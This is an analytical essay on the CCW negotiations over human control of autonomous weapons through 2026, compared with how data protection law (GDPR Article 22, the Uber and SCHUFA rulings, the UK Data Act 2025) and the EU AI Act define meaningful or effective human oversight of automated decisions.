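
The ICRC wants governments to write limits on autonomous weapons into new law, and most governments have tried to agree on a text through the CCW. The expert group replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its drafts, and then with "control and human judgment" in the report it adopted in September 2026. The last change did little more than move the word "control", but delegates argued over it at length because they thought it could affect what a commander must be able to do after launching a weapon.

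### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The eleven guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019 mention human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but not meaningful human control. In 2023, states asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law.

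This formula combined the wording of campaigners, who had long asked for human control, with that of the United States, which preferred "appropriate" levels of human judgment. It also stated the purpose of control, compliance with the law, which the original phrase had left out. The text had a separate section on answerability but addressed dignity only through a version of the Martens Clause and a request for "due regard for ethical considerations".

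The draft then listed measures that states should take, without setting numerical limits for any of them. A human in a responsible chain of command would assess the legal obligations. Users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it would have to either allow deactivation in time or destroy or disable itself.

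The term "context-appropriate" also left open when a human had to act. In 2025, the chair asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selected a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates still debating the term that September, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

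### Moving one word

At the group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed a new paragraph that put "control" first, calling for "control and human judgment", and dealt with context separately. It allowed humans to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.

Delegates gave their reasons in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record, so paraphrasing the speakers is safer than quoting them. In another United Nations transcript, the software turned "control and human judgment" into "controlling human judgment".

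Israel supported the change. It had objected to "human judgment and control" because the pairing could suggest that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain liked the new order because, its delegate said, human control is only one of several kinds of control that an army may need, and the critical thing is to keep human judgment in applying the law.

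Pakistan objected to the new phrase because "human" describes only "judgment" in it, whereas in the old phrase it describes both nouns. Pakistan feared that "control" alone could be read as control by a machine, perhaps even over itself. Yet people set the area, limit the duration, choose the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off.

Greece was less worried, because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. That answers the most literal version of Pakistan's objection, but the word "indirectly" still leaves room for doubt. On Britain's reading, one AI system monitoring another could count as a control, as long as the commander had judged the arrangement lawful. Pakistan would want to know what the commander could do if the monitoring system failed. Nigeria asked for wording to ensure that indirect control could not be control in name only.

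### What a commander can do after launch

Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC wanted strong wording, but none asked for constant direct control. Israel was therefore guarding against a reading that its main opponents had rejected. The more serious disagreement was about the condition that humans must determine that an attack will be lawful.

Norway thought the proviso implied that a judgment made before activation is enough. Sometimes it is, but Article 57's duty of constant care may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Norway was willing to accept the new word order if the paragraph also included an Irish proposal that humans make the necessary judgments and remain able to give effect to them while the weapon operated. Norway wanted to add that this included any reassessment required by changing circumstances.

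Pakistan made the related point that a commander might satisfy the proviso by deciding carefully and in good faith that an attack will be lawful, yet have no way to constrain what the weapon does next.

Singapore replied that a capacity to act throughout the operation seemed to mean constant human control, which contradicts autonomy. In air defence, threats arrive within seconds, so a human is unlikely to intervene meaningfully. Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated", because the law requires attackers to make a forecast but does not require perfect prediction.

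Norway answered that its wording would not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgment at some point, the human must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. This works fairly well for C-RAM, because little that happens in the seconds before the gun hits a mortar round is likely to require a new legal judgment, and an officer can switch the gun off before a friendly helicopter arrives.

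It is harder to apply to a weapon that searches for longer. Suppose the commander accepts a 3% risk to civilians and sends her loitering munition on a half-hour search with no link. Ten minutes later, a passing drone shows her that the radar has parked beside a clinic, but she can't recall the munition.

| Wording | What people must do | Does the half-hour search qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's proposal | Exercise control directly or indirectly, provided the use complies with IHL | Yes, if the attack is lawful |
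| The chair's draft | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply | Yes, if she determined this before launch |
| The Irish proposal with Norway's addition | Make the necessary judgments and be able to act on them when circumstances change | Doubtful, because she cannot act on what she has learned |

She could defend herself under the third wording by arguing that the half-hour limit gave effect to her judgment, since she chose it to keep the risk low. Norway might agree, because it accepted that the form of control depends on the context. That defence would be much weaker for a nine-hour search.

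Israel's version is the least demanding because it focuses on the legal outcome and lets armies choose how to reach it. Israel argued that international humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use. If that is correct, Israel's version adds nothing to the duty to obey the law, which may be why Israel found it acceptable.

The ICRC instead said that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Under this reading, a commander's determination about the effects is not enough, however careful it is, because she doesn't control effects she can't limit. The ICRC presented this requirement as existing law, so states could accept it without accepting a new standard.

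### Tools or obligations

The delegations also disagreed about whether the measures listed after these paragraphs were required. Israel regarded them as practical tools that an army may use where appropriate, and wanted the text to present them as examples. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC thought all of them were required for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It said they were already modest, since they set no maximum search area or duration.

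By then the chair had replaced the text's mention of the number of engagements with a broader reference to the scale of an operation. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway explained that requiring new authorization after a certain number of engagements makes a weapon's results more likely to remain consistent with its commander's intent. The ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier restriction limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

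The chair's introductory sentence avoided the main question by making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called clever. Pakistan would have preferred an obligation, but thought that if delegates couldn't agree on one, they should at least not make the measures optional.

### What the group adopted and what it cut

On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, but the report is dated Friday.

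A week later, he summarized the result at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. It also requires that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

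The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the measures in more detail. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They should appropriately limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models.

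These provisions apply only to weapons that fit the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out choose the specific targets and the timing. Before the adoption, the chair explained for the record what a "specific group of targets" meant, according to a United Nations transcript. A commander who picks out a particular formation of tanks has chosen a specific group, but if she tells the weapon to find tanks, the weapon selects among them and the system is still covered.

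The last day's changes favoured the states that wanted fewer constraints. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers from civil society had been asked to leave. They reportedly removed:

- language requiring the weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
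- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack

The newspaper relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Human Rights Watch also named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It reported that the final version also omitted earlier references to design and development, explainability and traceability. Austria complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. The accounts agree and are strong evidence that the cuts happened, but they are weaker evidence of who demanded each one.

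Some of the cuts matter more than others. The word "predictable" is gone, but the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which is part of what "predictable" would have required. Human Rights Watch also objected that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. But the chair's summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested that phrase, and Norway had understood it to include human rights law where it applies in war. The loss of human review is more serious, because it would have required someone to check the machine's choice of target, which "control and human judgment" does not clearly require. Without the words on ethics, people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have less in the text to rely on.

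Governments that accepted the report did not all interpret it the same way. Turkey said that the words on control neither created a new legal standard nor required constant direct control. It also read every "must" in the text as binding a state only as far as that state's existing obligations did. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

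### Does the term matter?

Human Rights Watch has treated the substance as more important than the term. Its statement to the final session (Human Rights Watch, 2026) urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one" and singled out the paragraph on the human role as one to keep, although the draft did not use "meaningful human control". Afterwards it welcomed the final report for affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, which differs slightly from the adopted wording by putting "human" back in front of "control".

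This attitude is sensible while the rest of the text is detailed. If a treaty required human review of targets and limited each search to thirty minutes, it would hardly matter whether its heading used "meaningful" or "appropriate". Norway took a similar view when it offered to accept the new word order if the other paragraphs preserved the essence of human control. But the group then removed several of the details, so the text's effect depends more on how governments interpret the general words.

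The original phrase is still used outside the negotiated text. Midway through the Review Conference, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A treaty had considerable support when the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW states to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. During the conference, the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a few governments could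 block the rest.

The United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria and six other states wanted a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, within a year. Another proposal allowed two years. 日本時事新聞 compared these plans with the result:

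| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of states | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of states | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 meeting of states | 10 a year |

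In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, writes that the proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and eventually just "an instrument". At about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

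The conference endorsed the elements from September and gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group must decide by consensus whether to recommend that states adopt the finished text as a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and his government called the result a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the previous one because the group will now write an instrument and not just its elements. But the question that divided the conference is still open, and the same states can block an answer in 2028.

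### What an open phrase can achieve

Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity for wording deliberately chosen so that each side can read it in its own way. Defenders usually argue that the alternative would be no agreement at all, and that people who have agreed on something find it easier to continue negotiating. In the CCW, a precise rule on human review would have lost the support of the United States and Russia, whereas the open wording let 128 states, including the main military powers, accept that control and human judgment are needed.

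How well vague wording works depends on what happens after it is adopted. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left unclear whether the IRA had to disarm before its political allies could join Northern Ireland's government. The dispute brought that government down more than once, but the peace mostly held, and in 2005 an independent commission confirmed that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use. By contrast, in 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war. The English text did not specify whether this meant all the territories, and governments still disagree about it. Northern Ireland had a commission to verify disarmament and parties that needed to keep working together. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no body that can impose an interpretation, and a government that dislikes the direction of talks can withhold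 its consent.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a more theoretical defence of leaving things unsaid in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. Judges with different views of punishment, for example, can agree that a sentence is too harsh. Leaving the reasons unsettled saves time and lets people cooperate without giving up their deepest commitments.

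Sunstein's main argument supports specific rules more than it supports the CCW text. One government might ban unsupervised nine-hour searches over towns to protect civilians, and another because it thinks machines should not choose whom to kill. They could sign the same ban without discussing dignity. States did something like this in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers. The CCW text's phrase "control and human judgment" reflects the opposite kind of agreement, which Sunstein also recognized, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Such a principle can still be useful, as constitutional guarantees of free speech are, but courts decide what those guarantees mean.

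What happened in November offers some support for the view that an open phrase only postpones the dispute. The September wording was open enough for everyone to accept, but it did not persuade Russia or the United States to begin negotiating a treaty. The conference then agreed on similarly open wording about the instrument's legal status. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

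Postponing a decision is also risky, because armies are already using autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets, and that his side launches such drones knowing that nothing in the chosen area will survive. The people who launched the drones chose the area and probably judged that only soldiers were in it. Under Israel's wording, that could be enough human control if the attack was lawful. Under Norway's, it would also matter whether they could have responded to a change, such as a soldier surrendering. If such attacks become routine before states choose between these readings, the more permissive one may prevail without any agreement.

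Still, the talks have narrowed the dispute. In 2013 it was unclear whether campaigners wanted a human to control every weapon continuously. By 2026 even the advocates of strong wording accepted that control could be indirect. The remaining disagreements are about whether a judgment before launch is always enough and whether the listed measures are obligatory. Another general phrase would not settle either question. A rule that a weapon must be recallable whenever its search lasts longer than a stated time would partly settle the first, although states would have to agree on the time.

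A group of willing states could write such a rule outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. In defending Japan's preference for consensus, 日本時事新聞 points out that the rule would bind only the states that joined, so Japan would accept limits that North Korea, Russia and China might not. Governments that want a clear standard may therefore have to choose between precise rules that the main military powers reject and an open phrase that those powers have accepted but interpret for themselves.

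## "Meaningful" human involvement in data protection and AI law

Under data protection law, a company's legal duties when it lets software refuse a loan or block a worker's account can depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. A regulator or court may have to decide whether one was, whereas the CCW has no body that can tell a government it has misread "control and human judgment". The decisions of regulators and courts have defined "meaningful" more fully than the weapons debate has, though mostly by establishing what does not count.

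### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as denying them a benefit or a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

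European regulators added the word "meaningful", which does not appear in Article 22, to close a loophole. On a literal reading of "solely", a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on every result. Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint advisory body, someone who routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

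The guidelines therefore specify who must be involved and in what, which "meaningful human control" leaves out, but not how thorough the review must be. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority still found, in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that nobody had fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. Its draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

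### The team in Cracow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the guidelines to Uber in April 2023. Four drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud wanted to know how it had decided to remove them. The GDPR entitled them to an explanation of the logic only if the decisions were automated, so the court had to determine whether a human had been meaningfully involved.

A lower court had ruled on the drivers' claims in March 2021, along with a second Uber case and one against Ola, a rival taxi app. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report that the Ola judgment was the first in the Netherlands to recognize a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision. But in the Uber case about removals, the judges accepted the company's account that its staff had made the decisions. The drivers' unions objected that the court had placed too much of the burden of proof on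 workers, according to the transport news site Pitane Blue.

On appeal, Uber again said that its Risk team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court ruled that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

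BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused three of the four drivers' requests for information, while the fourth driver had not sufficiently shown that his was wrongly refused. The court also rejected Uber's attempt to withhold the explanation as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court did not need to decide how long an investigation should last or what a reviewer should read, because Uber had too little evidence that a real investigation had taken place.

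Two related rulings on the same day concerned everyday automation. Ola's drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the app allocated rides. According to WageIndicator, a main legal question was whether such decisions affected drivers significantly. The court found that several of these processes counted as automated decisions, as did Uber's pricing and driver ratings.

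In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Given that finding, the authority did not have to judge whether a weak review was good enough. But according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber has appealed and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. If Uber can prove that its staff reviewed some of these cases, judges may have to decide how good those reviews needed to be.

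### A score that decides

Uber claimed that its own employees made the decisions, whereas SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders decided what to do with it. A lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant had asked the agency to explain its calculation and delete the data.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated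 the score.

The judgment also settled an old dispute about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to opt out. IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* had argued that regulators were turning an opt-out into a ban. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

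The Court considered what determined the result, not just who formally approved or refused the loan. This is sensible, but a high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence that the score determined the result, because a loan officer who read every file carefully would, like a careful targeting analyst, nearly always agree with an accurate score. The Court also did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. Verfassungsblog (2023) also says it is not clear that a score is a "decision", and points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

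### Britain puts the word into a statute

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of that version. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations stating that human involvement in certain kinds of case does or does not count as meaningful.

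This gives someone the authority to decide unforeseen cases, which Hart thought open-textured terms need. It would also let a minister declare a fairly cursory check meaningful.

The Act made the word "meaningful" less important in one way, because organisations may now make most significant decisions without a human as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved beforehand. An employer can therefore choose between having a person properly consider every applicant and automating the decision with the safeguards in place. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

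The rules are looser for the police and the intelligence services. Police may withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the process need only include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The C-RAM operator has such an opportunity for half a second, so nominal control could meet this requirement.

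The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the British regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
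- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

All this applies to every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Having humans design the system is not enough either, because they do so long before anyone's case arises.

The ICO's recruitment study, *Meaningful human involvement*, gives the example of a hiring manager who uses software that rates job candidates red, amber or green. She was trained to review every score, but she reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates' rejections are solely automated. So the same manager, with the same software and authority, is meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others. Most employers in the study believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the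 evidence suggested that many decisions had no meaningful human involvement in practice.

The criteria are not final. Consultation closed on 29 May, and a new Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. In mid-November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator has also been collecting evidence on AI agents for a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

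### "Effective" oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for "effective" rather than "meaningful" oversight. Developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

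When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, one provision requires at least two competent people to confirm the result separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under their law.

Article 14 requires that a system make human oversight possible, so a developer could comply by building a clear display and a stop button, even if a tired employee then ignores them. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 names automation bias, but naming it does not prevent it, and neither article requires anyone to show that the overseers actually catch errors.

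No court has had to interpret "effective" under these rules, because they do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the oversight duties for stand-alone systems are unchanged.

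### Why the word has more content here

Three features of data protection cases largely explain the difference from the weapons debate. There is one identifiable decision, someone who can challenge it, and a body that rules on the challenge. Each feature needs some qualification.

An identifiable decision helps because a judge can ask what the human did in that particular case. The ICO could separate the red candidates from the green ones only because each candidate had a separate result. But SCHUFA shows that the decision isn't always obvious. The Court of Justice had to determine whether the decision was the score or the loan refusal, so a court or regulator sometimes also defines the decision it is ruling on.

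A court can help only if someone brings a case. An EU directive restricted purely automated decisions in 1995, but the Court of Justice didn't rule on the GDPR's version of that restriction until 2023. Uber's drivers had support from organisations, including a French human rights group that collected the 171 complaints. Other people may not know they have anything to challenge. According to a survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. A rejected job candidate also can't see whether the manager opened her file.

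The three features also do not specify who bears the burden of proof. Uber lost the appeal largely because it could not produce evidence of real reviews. If drivers had been required to prove that nobody in Cracow had considered their cases, the same legal test would have given them little protection.

Most importantly, courts and regulators applying data protection law have so far faced an easier question. They have mainly had to distinguish real human involvement from token involvement, which is the clearest form of the distinction between meaningful and nominal control. They have not had to decide how much human judgment would make it acceptable to delegate something as serious as killing. A company that fails the test may have to explain itself, add safeguards or pay a fine. The GDPR also has separate rules on explanations and appeals, so human involvement does not have to serve every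 purpose by itself.

Harder cases are still disputed, such as a trained reviewer who spends a minute on each file and agrees with the software 95% of the time. Under the guidelines, reviewers should consider all the relevant data, which may be unrealistic when a system uses thousands of variables. People also disagree about whether to keep the general prohibition. Britain has dropped it, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would allow this even where a human could have made the decision.

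### Could the same tests work for weapons?

They could not apply directly. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the ICO's criteria were written for employers and banks. But armies or treaty drafters could borrow them. Applied to examples from earlier sections, and taking the press account of Lavender as accurate, they would give these results:

| Arrangement | Does a human act on this case before the effect? | Does she consider the relevant facts? | Meaningful involvement? |
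|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reads a green candidate's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager glances at a red candidate | Yes | No | No |
| Analyst checks only that a target is male | Yes | No | No |
| Operator sees a picture of the radar for twenty seconds | Yes | Some of them | Arguable |
| Munition searches for half an hour with no link | No | Only before launch | No |

The criteria work well for software that recommends targets. Each recommendation is an identifiable decision about a particular person or place, and the army can record what the analyst looked at. An analyst who checks only a target's sex resembles the manager who glances at red candidates, and having the authority to disagree does not make either review meaningful. The AI Act's two-person rule could also help, since a second, separate check might catch cases where one man is mistaken for another.

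Weapons that search for their own targets are a harder case. The half-hour search would fail the criteria no matter how well the commander understood the munition and the area. Israel and Wood would reject that result because they accept judgment exercised before launch.

The ICO insists on review of each case to protect each individual from a decision that no human considered. That aim is closer to the demand for dignity than to the demand for fewer civilian deaths. But the ICO accepts that some decisions can be made in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine then applies the rule, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's. A commander who programs a munition to strike one known radar is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker if the munition must use its sensors to identify which of several objects is a radar.

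The institutions would be harder to copy than the criteria. A driver can appeal against losing her account, but a person killed in an attack cannot contest the decision, and armies keep much of the evidence secret. Standards can drop in such conditions. British law, for example, lets the intelligence services rely on a mere opportunity to intervene.

Still, survivors and relatives can sometimes bring the challenge, as they did over a 2007 Dutch airstrike on a walled farmhouse near Chora, in Afghanistan. In 2022 a court in The Hague held that the Dutch state had acted unlawfully because it could not adequately explain why it had considered the farmhouse a military target. As in the Uber appeal, the defendant lost for lack of evidence about its own decision. A treaty could build on this by requiring armies to record what a human considered before each strike, or before each launch if the weapon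 then selects its own targets, and to show those records to an independent investigator. States could adopt that duty before agreeing on how much control is enough, then use the investigator's findings to work out a threshold from actual cases.
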